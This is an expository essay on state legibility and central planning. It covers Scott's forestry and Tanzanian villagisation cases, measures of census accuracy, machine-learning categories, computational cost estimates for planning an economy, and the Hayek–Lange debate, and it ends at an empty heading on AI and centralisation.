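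Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had his assistants walk side by side through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree, and mark every tree with the right nail. They then counted the nails they had left to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size would yield, checked this against real trees and compiled tables. With these tables and some field tests, a forester could estimate the timber in an entire forest and how fast it was growing.

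The tables left out everything that brought the state no revenue, including peasants' use of the forest for grazing, fodder, thatch, bedding, resin and medicines.

After building this filter, the foresters changed the forest to fit their tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted the trees all at once in straight rows. Suppose a hectare holds 400 trees, each belonging to one of five species and one of five size classes. Listing the species and size class of every tree would take about 1,860 bits. If all the trees are spruces of the same age and size, a single entry for size describes the hectare and takes 2.3 bits. Workers with little training could also manage such a forest by following a few written rules, and researchers could test a fertiliser more easily because so little else varied.

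Norway spruce was hardy, grew quickly and sold well. At first, the new forests reversed the decline in the wood supply, raised the return on the land and shortened the time between harvests. Forestry schools in France and the United States taught the German method, and Britain hired a German to manage the forests of India and Burma. A crop of spruce could take 80 years to mature, so the method looked successful for longer than a forester's career.

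Problems appeared with the second crop. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first spruces grew where broadleaved trees had stood, so their shallow roots could follow the deep channels left by the old roots and feed on the mild humus from the old leaves. Spruce needles rot much more slowly and make the soil more acidic. The soil also became more compact, so the second generation had shallower roots and fewer nutrients. Foresters had cleared away the dead wood where many insects, birds and mammals that helped build the soil had lived. Storms could flatten whole stands of same-age trees, and pests that specialised in spruce multiplied.

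The old forest had buffered these disturbances. Suppose a forest has five species in equal numbers, and each has an independent 2% chance a year of catching a disease that kills all its trees. On average the forest loses 2% of its trees a year, the same as a pure spruce forest with one such disease. But the chance of losing every tree in a given year is one in 50 for the spruce forest and about one in 300 million for the mixed forest.

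The forest was now easier to describe but harder to keep alive, so foresters had to supply responses of their own. They bought fertiliser and insecticide, put up nesting boxes to replace hollow trees, reintroduced spiders, and raised ant colonies that local schoolchildren looked after.

The desire for legibility doesn't explain all of this. Some German foresters favoured mixed forests, and by the 1880s there were warnings about disease and poor soil, but owners had a strong financial reason to ignore them. To an owner who discounts the future at 3% a year, losing a quarter of a harvest 80 years from now matters about as much as losing 2.3% of a harvest today. Such an owner might have planted spruce even with perfect knowledge of ecology. Scott says that commercial and bureaucratic reasoning coincided here. He gives no figure for the early gain to set against the later loss, so his account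 doesn't establish that the spruce forests produced less wood in total than the old ones would have.

### Villagisation in Tanzania

When Tanzania became independent, about 11 million of its 12 million rural people lived scattered across the countryside. Julius Nyerere, its leader, wanted them to live in villages, where the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water and they could farm together with tractors. He called the policy *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood". It began in 1967 as a call for volunteers, became compulsory in 1973 and had broken down by the late 1970s (Lal, 2014, *Self Reliance and the State*).

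Scott estimates that officials moved at least 5 million people. *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 80% of the rural population was living in planned villages within a few years. Nyerere had urged officials not to use force, but in some places police burned or pulled down the houses of people who wouldn't leave.

Officials often put the new villages along main roads, where they could easily reach and inspect them. Roughly 60% of the villages stood on semiarid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation, so people had to walk a long way to usable fields and couldn't guard their crops against pests. Agricultural officers also wanted one crop to a field, planted in rows, although farmers in the coffee districts had good reasons to grow coffee with bananas and beans. Some officials made families dismantle a house and move it 50 feet because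 it was out of line with the others.

Food production fell so far that Tanzania had to import huge quantities between 1973 and 1975. A drought in 1974 halved the harvest after two poor years, and it's hard to say how much villagisation added to the shortage.

Nyerere had trouble judging the policy because he relied largely on his officials' statistics. They competed to report the most people moved, wells drilled and fields cleared. By his count, the number of villagers rose from 2 million in 1973 to 13 million in 7,684 villages about three years later. But a truckload of angry people at a site marked with surveyors' stakes counted as a village, and so did some places where people had always lived. The new villages were easy to count, but the statistics didn't measure whether they could feed themselves.

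The policy did better at building national identity. Using surveys from around two decades after it ended, Carlitz and colleagues compared people who had been of primary school age during the policy with people slightly too old or too young, in districts with more and less villagisation. For each additional standard deviation of villagisation, the exposed group identified with Tanzania over their ethnic group 0.23 standard deviations more strongly. They also had more respect for the state's authority. Carlitz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the political lessons taught in the planned villages' schools, since villagisation alone seems to have had little effect. The exposed group was also less inclined to demand democratic accountability, and no more trusting of other ethnic groups.

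So the policy failed if the essential variable is food, and partly succeeded if it is national unity. The families whose houses burned had no say in which variable was treated as essential.

### When legibility leads to disaster

Scott calls legibility an ordinary tool of government, as necessary for welfare as for tyranny. In his view, a full disaster requires three other things. The first is what he calls high modernism, an uncritical faith that experts can redesign society scientifically, often combined with a taste for straight lines. The second is an authoritarian state willing to impose the design by force, and the third is a society too weak to resist, perhaps after a war, a revolution or colonial rule. High modernists in a parliamentary country have to negotiate with organised citizens, and Scott thinks their plans can then lead to useful reforms.

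People who protest a plan supply information it left out. A planner who has to persuade farmers will hear that a site has no water before moving them there. In Tanzania, village meetings consisted mostly of lectures and instructions, so plans were rarely corrected this way, though people limited the damage by evading the rules.

How well central control works also depends on the task. Soviet collective farms grew wheat and rye reasonably well, but did badly with fruit, vegetables and eggs, most of which came from families' tiny private plots. Wheat needs little attention until the harvest, machines can cut it, and it stores well. Raspberries need the right soil, yearly pruning and several pickings by hand, and they spoil within days. A central office can run a wheat farm with a few rules, while a raspberry grower needs many more responses and has to choose among them quickly.

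Scott accepts that central direction may be best for flood control, transport networks and epidemics, where experts need standard information from hundreds of places. In vaccination, for example, most people can take the same dose despite their many differences, so a health service mainly has to know who has had it. That takes 1 bit per person and a reliable register. A census likewise lets a government send teachers where there are children and relief where people are poor. Unlike the forester's tables, the standard categories in these cases keep the differences that call for different responses.

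### Measuring legibility

In *The Art of Counting the Governed* (2013), Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang measured legibility from mistakes in censuses and connected the accuracy of a census with the presence of the state. People who rarely need to prove their age often round it to a number ending in 0 or 5, which demographers call age-heaping. If everyone reported their age correctly, each final digit should account for about 10% of ages, after a correction for there being more young people than old. The Myers index adds up how far the ten shares are from 10% and halves the total.

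Suppose a fifth of the population rounds to the nearest multiple of five. The digits 0 and 5 will then have 18% each and the other eight digits 8% each. The deviations add up to 32 points, so the index is 16. This is also the percentage of people who gave a wrong digit, since a fifth of those who round were already at a multiple of five.

Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, a set of study notes on Lee and Zhang's later work, describes data from 370 censuses between 1960 and 2012. Lee and Zhang expected states with more accurate censuses to be better at collecting taxes and providing public goods, and the published research broadly supports this. However, age-heaping is an indirect measure. Schools also teach people to give their exact age, so researchers have to separate the effect of the state's records from that of education.

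Other researchers study the records that states keep. In *The Lay of the Land*, Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2019) built an index covering 85 states from 1789 onward, based on whether each had a regular census, statistical yearbooks, civil and population registers, and a statistical agency. In *No taxation without informational foundation*, Vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer combined cross-country statistics with the histories of Argentina and Chile, and concluded that better information helps states develop their ability to tax.

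Better information doesn't always achieve much. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), a study of the land register that Napoleon introduced in France, argues that the effects may remain local when politics is unstable. In *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, Phillips measured how well governments know their own schools and clinics by comparing different official records of the same school. He found that "not much" happens when a school or clinic becomes legible. Taxation is different because officials who know who owns a field have most of what they need to send a bill, while officials who know that a school has no teachers still have to provide them.

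Officials can also distort the data they collect, so *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) separates what a state's census system can record from how the figures change as they pass up the bureaucracy. Nyerere's village counts would probably have rated well for what the state could record, but poorly for how much officials altered the figures afterward.

### Markets and successful simplifications

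Companies simplify the world too. A supermarket that buys only apples of a certain size may do as much as any ministry to reduce the number of varieties in an orchard. Scott calls global capitalism perhaps the most powerful force for uniformity today, but says that capitalists, unlike governments, need simplification to be profitable. That need helps prevent schemes like the straightened rows of houses in Tanzania, but it would not have prevented the spruce forests, which were very profitable for 80 years.

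In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist Brad DeLong (1999) praises Scott's book but thinks it repeats Friedrich Hayek's arguments about local knowledge without giving Hayek enough credit. He also asks why Scott begins with failed forestry in Germany. A century or so earlier, farmers in England had used systematic experiments to learn which crop rotations and fertilisers would keep their land productive.

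Scott's cases are disasters, which limits what he can prove. They are a fair test of whether all four of his conditions are necessary, because a disaster that lacked one of them would refute the claim. But without also counting successes, he can't show how often the four together end in disaster, or how often legibility does more good than harm.

DeLong's comparison also suggests a condition missing from Scott's list. A farmer who tries a new rotation finds out within a few years whether it works. Scott notes that three crops of maize take three years, while three crops of trees may take 200. Simplifying a system is much safer if the people who do it will see any damage in time to reverse it and will bear the losses themselves.

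### Machine learning and uniform categories

Modern companies can learn a lot about people without standardising them first. *James C Scott legibility and the omnipresence of tech*, from the American think tank AEI, applies Scott's idea to social media platforms, which seem to have unusual insight into their users' lives. Perhaps a state could use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past records, to govern without changing local customs.

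It could use finer categories. A welfare office that decides claims by asking three yes-or-no questions can distinguish eight kinds of claimant. A model that uses 30 yes-or-no facts can distinguish more than a billion, enough in most countries to put every claimant in a separate category. Similarly, a forester with aerial photographs and a good model might estimate the timber in a mixed forest tree by tree, without needing the trees to be in straight rows.

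But the rows also made planting and felling cheap, and spruce was in demand. Better measurement removes only one of the reasons for simplifying a forest. Similarly, if the welfare office can only grant or refuse a claim, its 30 facts still lead to one of two responses, so somebody with an unusual need may be no better off.

Training a model also brings back the need for uniform categories, because someone has to label the past cases. If one district counts a late form as fraud while another counts only a forged one, the model will learn a mixture of the two definitions. It can't learn from what nobody recorded. A model trained to predict timber revenue in 1800 might have been far more accurate than Beckmann's nails, but it would have left out the fodder and the soil just as completely.

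With eight categories and a million past claims, the office has an average of 125,000 cases in each. Nearly all of the billion possible combinations have no past cases, so the model has to treat some claimants as similar, which creates categories that officials didn't choose and claimants can't easily inspect. A woman refused under the three-question rule can point to the answer the office got wrong. She would find it much harder to challenge a score based on 30 facts, or to check that her neighbour got the same treatment.

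Hamilton and colleagues describe AI-assisted decisions as the latest in a long series of ways, going back to the invention of writing, to extend what a society can remember and compute. They also point out that in an election, voters supply the information and a central commission collects it and calculates the result. Every voter marks the same kind of ballot, which is a large part of why the losers can accept the count. A government might be able to predict the votes quite accurately from people's purchases and messages, but it would have no comparable way to prove to the losing side that it had counted everyone equally.

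## Estimating the computation needed to coordinate an economy

A government with enough computing power might be able to run an economy without simplifying it first. Economists have argued since the 1930s about how much computation that would take. Ludwig von Mises had claimed that socialist planners couldn't compare methods of production without market prices for machines and materials. Some socialists answered that planners could work out suitable prices from the equations of supply and demand. The economist Lionel Robbins objected that this would require solving millions of equations, and that the data would be out of date before anyone had solved them.

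Computers have made it possible to quantify Robbins's objection, but the estimates differ enormously. For an economy with 12 million products, one standard method takes about 240 billion arithmetical operations, which an ordinary computer could finish in under a minute. Another is guaranteed to finish within about 17 trillion trillion operations, which would take the same computer 54 million years. The two methods do different jobs, but most of the gap arises because the larger figure covers the worst possible case.

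### Soviet product counts

The figure of 12 million is the economist Alec Nove's count of identifiably different products in the Soviet Union in 1983, down to particular types of ball-bearing. Shalizi, who quotes it in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), warns that it does not show differences in quality and may leave out services. Cockshott and Cottrell (1999), in *Economic planning, computers and labor values*, cite Yun's estimate of 24 million items for the mid-1980s, which is twice Nove's figure but close by the standards of this subject.

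Soviet planners balanced supply and demand for only a tiny fraction of these products. According to Yun, the state planning committee, Gosplan, drew up annual balances for just 2,000 goods. Including balances by the supply committee and the industrial ministries, the total was about 200,000, so each category covered 120 items on average. A factory told to make 10,000 pumps could make whichever were easiest and still meet its target. Yun describes enterprises that fulfilled their plans without making what particular users needed. The Soviet record is therefore good evidence about planning with coarse categories, but it doesn't settle whether planning in full detail would work.

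### Balancing a plan

Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed, starts from what each industry uses up. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. Final users want 50 tonnes of coal and 90 tonnes of steel. The mines must produce more than 50 tonnes, because the steelworks burn coal, and the steelworks must produce more than 90, because the mines use steel. Let d be the list of final demands, x the list of total outputs, and A the table of inputs per unit of output. Total output has to cover both uses, so

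$$x = Ax + d, \qquad x = (I - A)^{-1}d$$

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad d = \begin{pmatrix} 50 \\ 90 \end{pmatrix}, \quad x = \begin{pmatrix} 100 \\ 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each industry makes 100 tonnes. The steelworks burn 50 tonnes of the coal, and the mines use 10 tonnes of the steel.

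Fernández Salguero (2026) points out in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* that the formula works only if the inverse exists and has no negative entries. If a tonne of coal took two tonnes of steel to produce, the two industries would use up everything they made, so no plan could supply final users.

Inverting the whole table by the standard method takes about n³ multiplications for n products. Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Cottrell, an economist, calculate that 10 million products would need 10²¹ multiplications, which would take more than 3,000 years at 10 billion a second. But planners can avoid the inversion by starting with the final demands, adding the inputs needed to meet them, then the inputs needed to make those inputs, and so on.

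| Round | Coal (tonnes) | Steel (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| 3 | 99.75 | 99.75 |
| 4 | 99.875 | 99.975 |

Each round takes one multiplication and one addition for every input that a product uses. Most products use only a few of the others directly, so nearly all the entries in A are zero and the computer can skip them. With 12 million products, 100 inputs each and 100 rounds, the total is 2.4 × 10¹¹ operations. Cockshott and Cottrell make a similar estimate with 631 inputs per product, and their estimated computing time falls from 3,000 years to about six seconds.

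This is a strong answer to Robbins, but it assumes that someone has already decided how much of each product final users should get, and that there is only one way to make each product, with fixed proportions of inputs. The balanced plan may also require more machines or workers than the country has.

Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990) deals with limited stocks. His program needs a target output for each product in advance. It scores each product by how close its output comes to the target, and penalises a shortfall much more than it rewards a surplus. It then moves resources from high-scoring industries to low-scoring ones until further moves gain little. He estimated that this would take 10 to 100 billion steps for a million products. In trials on invented economies, the program at first left usable stocks idle, so he added random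 changes to help it escape mediocre plans.

### Choosing a plan

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked on the harder problem of finding the best feasible plan. His method, linear programming, maximises the total value of output without using more of any resource than is available. Suppose a workshop has 80 planks and 50 hours of labour. A chair takes one plank and one hour, and a table takes two planks and one hour. If the planner values a chair at 3 and a table at 5, the best plan is 20 chairs and 30 tables, with a total value of 210.

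In general, let y be the quantities to produce, v their values, C the resources each unit uses and r the resources available. The problem is then

$$\text{maximise } v \cdot y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Cy \le r, \; y \ge 0$$

The solution also gives each resource a shadow price, which is the value of one more unit of it. The shadow price of a plank is 2, because an 81st plank would let the workshop make a table in place of one of its chairs. The shadow price of an hour is 1, because a 51st hour would let it make two chairs in place of one table.

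With these prices, a manager can make good decisions without seeing the whole plan. A stool that takes one plank and two hours costs 4, so it's worth making only if the planner values it at more than 4. Planners might then be able to announce the prices and leave the rest to managers, but Shalizi reports that nobody knows how to find the prices more easily than the plan itself.

Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replies that Cockshott has shown only how to add up the resources a plan requires, not how to choose the plan, and that sparse balancing methods date from the early 19th century. Telling every factory to use the most efficient technique doesn't help, because the most efficient technique usually depends on the relative values of the inputs. In the workshop, a method that used one less plank and one more hour of labour would be worth adopting, but not if planks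 were plentiful and labour scarce.

### The estimates for 12 million products

Shalizi bases his own estimate on interior-point methods, which have the best guarantees he knows of for linear programming. With n variables, m constraints and a permitted error of ε, the number of operations is at most proportional to

$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

If m and n are both 12 million, this comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, leaving out the logarithm and the constant of proportionality. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need 196 days.

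But the formula covers the hardest possible problem of that size, and practical problems are usually far easier. Shalizi mentions that good commercial software could already handle 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop machine. Five minutes at 100 billion operations a second is 3 × 10¹³ operations, and the formula gives more than 500 billion times as many.

Interior-point methods also run out of memory. Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *PDLP*, tried one from Gurobi, a leading commercial package, on 11 very large problems, and it exceeded their one-terabyte memory limit on eight. In each round, their own method, PDLP, shifts production towards goods worth more than their inputs at the current shadow prices, then raises the price of any resource the plan overuses. Each of these two steps needs one multiplication by a sparse table, so a round takes about twice as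 much computation as a round of balancing. PDLP solved eight of the 11 problems to within 1% of the best value in under six days each, on a single machine.

The number of rounds is hard to predict. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, 2026) reports solutions with a related method that took from 1,200 to 935,040 rounds. If we again assume 100 non-zero entries per product, that range gives an estimate between the other two.

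| Calculation | Operations | At 10¹⁰ a second | At 10¹⁸ a second | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse balance | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 24 seconds | Under a microsecond | Choice of goods and methods |
| Sparse linear program | 6 × 10¹² to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 10 minutes to 5 days | Under 5 milliseconds | Any guarantee on the number of rounds |
| Interior-point bound | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 54 million years | 196 days | The structure that makes real problems easier |

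The times for the faster machine are unrealistically short for the two sparse methods, because processors doing this kind of work spend much of their time waiting for data. All three estimates also leave out the work of collecting the data and deciding what each product is worth.

### From millions of variables to billions

A real plan would need more than 12 million variables. A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so Shalizi argues that planners have to treat the same coat in two cities as two goods, or the plan will ignore transport. With a thousand locations, the 12 million products become 12 billion variables. In his formula, the time to compute a plan grows as n³·⁵, where n is the number of variables, so a thousand times as many variables take about 30 billion times as long. If a computer could solve the smaller problem in one second, the larger would take roughly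 a thousand years.

Deza and colleagues have now solved a slightly larger problem, with 13.6 billion variables, in 32 minutes on 76 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. They checked the solution separately against the original problem. Shalizi's thousand-year estimate was much less certain than it looked, because it multiplied the solving time observed on ordinary problems by a growth rate for the worst ones.

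The result falls well short of a national plan, though. The problem is an artificial one of shipping 34 commodities from factories to warehouses and then to five stores, and most of its variables are possible routes. It has exactly 60,005 constraints per commodity, which suggests that nothing links one commodity to another. Shalizi had already considered splitting a plan into independent parts like this, and rejected the idea because every industry in a real economy competes for the same labour. Difficulty also depends on much more than size. One problem in the 11-problem benchmark has only 32 million variables but took eight hours to solve on eight GPUs, and a harder version remains unsolved.

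Companies already solve linear programs with billions of variables, repeatedly and under time pressure, according to *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (2026). These problems have a special structure that lets a computer divide the work among many processors. A linear program for a whole economy might have enough of this structure too, but nobody has written one in full detail to find out.

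### Fixed costs and planners' values

Linear programming assumes that the ten-thousandth chair takes the same resources as the first, which is often false. Shalizi gives the example of a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which takes a large minimum amount of resources however few passengers it carries. A planner can't run half a flight, and the average of two good plans may be a bad one. Mathematicians call such problems non-convex.

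A country deciding which of 50 possible sites should get a steelworks has 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, combinations to choose from. Good software can discard most of these without examining them and often finds excellent answers, but no known method quickly solves every problem of this type. The recent records don't bear on this difficulty. Two of the benchmark problems, both about shipping networks, are simplified to allow fractions where the originals required whole numbers.

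The planner's values are a bigger problem. If the workshop's planner valued a chair at 1 instead of 3, the best plan would be 40 tables and no chairs. A national planner needs a value for every good in every place. Somebody who assigned one value a second, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 20 months for 12 million products and nearly 1,700 years for 12 billion. Shalizi applies Ashby's law to argue that a dictator, as one person, can't have real preferences about so many things. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would fill in the details, and each detail is also a choice about who gets what.

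As a partial answer, Cockshott and Cottrell would pay people in tokens for hours worked and mark each consumer good with the total labour that went into it, including the labour in its materials. Shops would adjust prices until the goods sold. Planners would order more coats if a coat containing ten hours of labour sold for 12 tokens, and fewer if it sold for eight. People would vote only on broad questions, such as how much labour to spend on health care.

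This means planners don't have to guess what each coat is worth. But Shalizi told a commenter who also favoured tokens that he couldn't see how exchanging them for goods differed from a market. Labour content is also an imperfect guide to cost in the short run, since a machine that every factory wants may have taken no longer to build than one standing idle. Shalizi accepts planning on a smaller scale, where planners have good data and a clear goal, and expects that scale to grow with computing power.

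### Computing and communicating

A planner also has to get the data. Hamilton and colleagues distinguish where a society's information is from where it does its computing. In an auction, for example, the bidders know what they would pay, but a central auctioneer works out who has won.

A linear plan needs little data. A table of 12 million products with 100 inputs each has 1.2 billion entries, which would fit on a phone at eight bytes each. Separate tables for a thousand locations would take about 10 terabytes. This estimate assumes that people can express what they know as entries in a table, but much of their knowledge may be tacit.

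The economist Leonid Hurwicz compared economic systems by their message spaces, roughly the number of figures people have to exchange to confirm that an allocation is efficient. Suppose 1,000 people trade 100 goods. A price system needs 99 relative prices and 99 trades for each person except the last, whose trades follow from everyone else's, for a total of 99,000 figures. If the goods are divisible, people's preferences are well behaved, and a technical condition stops people from packing two figures into one, no other system that always reaches an efficient result can use fewer. This total covers only confirming an allocation that someone has already proposed, and finding it may take many more figures.

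Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved that dividing L indivisible goods efficiently can require communication that grows exponentially with L. Suppose two people are dividing an airport's landing slots. Each has no use for fewer than half the slots and is fully satisfied with more than half. A set of exactly half may or may not be enough, depending on which slots it contains. If knowing whether one such set is enough doesn't help predict whether any other is, then in the hardest cases the two people must exchange at least as many bits as there are possible sets of half the slots.

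| Slots | Possible halves, and so bits needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 252 |
| 20 | 184,756 |
| 30 | 155 million |
| 50 | 126 trillion |

A faster computer can't reduce these numbers, because the two users have the missing information. Markets and planners face the same limit. In practice, people's preferences have a lot of constraint in Ashby's sense. For example, an airline that wants a morning slot and an evening slot can say so in a sentence. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt claims that an allocation method works for any preferences, but it doesn't show that allocating real slots is hopeless.

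Moving data also takes time inside a computer. Deza and colleagues found that four GPUs took 112.7 seconds to do a fixed amount of work on one of the shipping problems, compared with 107.2 seconds for a single GPU, because exchanging data took more time than the extra GPUs saved. Skipping exchanges with GPUs that had nothing to contribute cut the estimated traffic on a different problem by 93%, and the solver ran 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

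### Market prices are hard to compute too

If finding the right prices is hard for a planner, it is also hard for a market. Economists usually describe the ideal market outcome as an equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good. Shalizi points out that most research on how hard it is to find shadow prices is about finding these equilibrium prices.

Sometimes no prices will produce the best outcome. Suppose two neighbouring plots of land are for sale. A builder would pay £3 million for both but has no use for one alone. A farmer would pay £2 million for either but doesn't need two. The best outcome is for the builder to have both. But to stop the farmer from buying one, each plot must cost at least £2 million. The pair would then cost at least £4 million, which is more than the builder would pay.

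In real markets, people trade at whatever prices they can agree on without first solving the whole problem, even though this leaves some goods unsold and some workers idle. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell showing that trading in pairs can get close to equilibrium prices in time proportional to n², much faster than the known guarantees for centralised methods. But the outcome depends on who meets whom, so it may differ from the equilibrium that a central calculation would find. It would be unfair to reject planning for failing to find the perfect plan when markets aren't expected to find the perfect prices.

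### Planning for contingencies

All these estimates assume that planners know what will happen. Goods that spoil, or that people need at a particular time, have to be counted separately for each date as well as each place. With 12 million products, 1,000 locations and 12 months, a plan has 144 billion variables. If it must also specify what to do in every combination of ten independent events, such as a drought or a port strike, that number rises 1,024-fold to about 147 trillion. With 60 such events, a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need more than 5,000 years to read each variable once.

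Planners can avoid most of this computation by waiting to see which events occur. In Ashby's game, the regulator R doesn't need a reply to every row in advance if it can work one out after the disturbance D picks a row. A computer that can rebalance the economy in a few minutes could do so each morning, using only the events that have happened. Many events also affect just a few products, and planners can handle those separately.

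But some preparations have to be made in advance, such as buying a hospital generator before a power cut or storing grain before a harvest fails. To decide how much grain to store, planners must compare what would happen with and without the reserve across many possible harvests, including ones that coincide with a war or a blocked port. Recalculating quickly after a harvest fails helps them distribute the grain they have, but it can't replace grain they didn't store.

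## Bringing dispersed knowledge to one decision-maker

A computer can find the best plan only after someone has entered how much steel each machine needs, how much labour is available in each town and how much people want each good. Economists of the Austrian school, who led the case against socialist planning, came to see collecting this knowledge as the main difficulty. They think this difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power.

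### From Mises to Hayek

Mises opened the debate in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He described an economy in which people still buy consumer goods with money, but the state owns every factory, machine and raw material. Because nobody trades these things, they have no prices. Suppose planners can build a bridge with 1,000 tonnes of steel and 2,000 of concrete, or with 600 tonnes of steel and 5,000 of concrete. If concrete costs £100 a tonne and steel £800, the second design is £20,000 cheaper. If steel costs £700, the first design is £20,000 cheaper. Without prices, an engineer can list the materials for both bridges but can't tell which one wastes resources.

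Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and socialist, answered in 1936 and 1937 that planners could find prices by trial and error. In his scheme, which Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* calls market socialism, a central board sets prices for state industries' products and adjusts them until supply equals demand. Suppose the board prices steel at £100 a tonne. Factories order 1,200 tonnes and the steelworks offer 800, so the board raises the price. At £160, orders fall to 960 tonnes and the steelworks offer 1,040, so the board lowers it. At £150, factories order 1,000 tonnes and the steelworks offer the same amount. The board never needs to know why any factory wants steel, and nobody has to solve Robbins's millions of equations. Lange later thought that computers made even trial and error unnecessary. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) reports his 1967 claim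 that an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no single mind ever has all the information relevant to planning an economy. If one did, planning would be a problem of pure logic. One person knows that a machine is idle, another that a cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Officials can't pass this knowledge on as statistics without lumping together things that differ in place or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", who also needs to know how scarce things are elsewhere and can learn this from prices.

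Lange's board also uses prices, so the two men agreed more than their politics suggests. They disagreed about who should set prices, and therefore about how detailed and up to date prices could be. A builder can't learn from a board's price for steel whether the right grade is available nearby this afternoon. Langbert, a critic of Lange, argues that planners could never adjust prices flexibly enough for trial and error to work. A modern computer could revise billions of prices a day, but it would still need data on each shortage from a person or sensor that had detected it.

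### Four obstacles

Hayek's argument combines several obstacles, three of which Gogoll (2026) lists in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*: knowledge is scattered among many people, much of it is tacit, and it changes quickly. Later Austrian economists put more weight on a fourth, that some knowledge doesn't exist until people act and compete. Ashby's law helps separate these obstacles, because only some limit how closely a regulator's responses can track the disturbances.

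Scattered knowledge limits the regulator's information only if communication is slow or expensive. Suppose 100,000 lorries leave their depots each day, each with one of 16 levels of free space. Reporting every lorry's level takes 400,000 bits, which a phone can send in under a second. In 1945, the same reports might have taken 100,000 telegrams.

Knowledge that soon goes out of date must reach the centre in time to be used. If the depots report their free space at the end of the day, the centre gets every figure after the lorries have left, so its instructions can reflect only patterns that repeat from day to day.

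Tacit knowledge is harder to communicate. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, observed that "we can know more than we can tell." Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks to extend a loan. She is responding to his posture and the rhythm of his speech, but she couldn't list the cues. These cues never reach the centre, which further limits its information.

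However, the limit applies less widely than it first appears. If the bank can only extend or refuse the loan, the manager's judgement contains at most 1 bit, and she can send that without explaining her reasons. But a head office that always follows her advice has left the decision to her. If it can fund only one of ten doubtful loans, it also needs to know how confident each manager is and what she has already considered.

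A better channel to the centre can't carry knowledge that people have yet to create by acting. For example, nobody knows whether a new product will sell, including the people who will later buy it. R knows what every response will do in Ashby's game, but here some entries in the table are blank until someone plays them.

A central planner can run experiments too, but competition has the advantage of producing more independent guesses. If 100 firms each have an independent 2% chance of finding a successful product, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. A ministry could also run 100 trials, but if it based them all on the same mistaken idea of what people want, they would probably all fail. It could avoid this by funding rival teams and letting each follow its own judgement, but it would then give up much of its control over what gets tried.

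### A model of who should be in charge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to Hayek's conclusion if AI can collect local knowledge. Their model has two local managers and a headquarters. Suppose each manager runs a café. All three can put effort into things that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Their effort depends on how much of the gain they expect to keep, which depends on who would control the cafés if they disagreed.

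The three divide the gains by the Shapley value. This rule imagines them joining the business in a random order and pays each person the average of what they add on arrival. The managers can work together only through headquarters. Two numbers then matter:

- The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés than when it works with hers alone.
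- Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the value of that effort, with headquarters and her own café, that she could produce without headquarters.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort is worth £60 when she has her own café and help from headquarters. The table shows what the hour adds in each case.

| When the manager joins | Probability | Headquarters owns both cafés | Each manager owns her café |
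|---|---|---|---|
| Before headquarters | 1/2 | £0 | £60α |
| After headquarters but before the other manager | 1/6 | £60λ | £60 |
| Last | 1/3 | Same as under local ownership | Same as under central ownership |

Leaving out the last row, the manager expects £10λ for the hour under central ownership and £10 + £30α under local ownership. Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to make the effort if

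$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

If α is 0.5, λ must be above 2.5, so joint direction has to make her effort more than two and a half times as valuable. If she can produce nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, and this could make central ownership better even at a lower λ.

Now suppose that each café is useless without its manager's knowledge, which she can't transfer. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager has joined, it can run only hers. The £60λ in the table falls to £60, so each manager expects £10 under central ownership and still expects £10 + £30α under local ownership. Headquarters has the same incentives either way. Local ownership is now better however large λ is, as long as a manager can produce something alone.

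The model reaches Hayek's conclusion for a different reason. Hayek thought a distant planner would make bad decisions for lack of knowledge. In the model, everyone's knowledge gets used once all three cooperate, and central ownership does harm because it gives managers less reason to acquire knowledge.

### How AI could shift control to the centre

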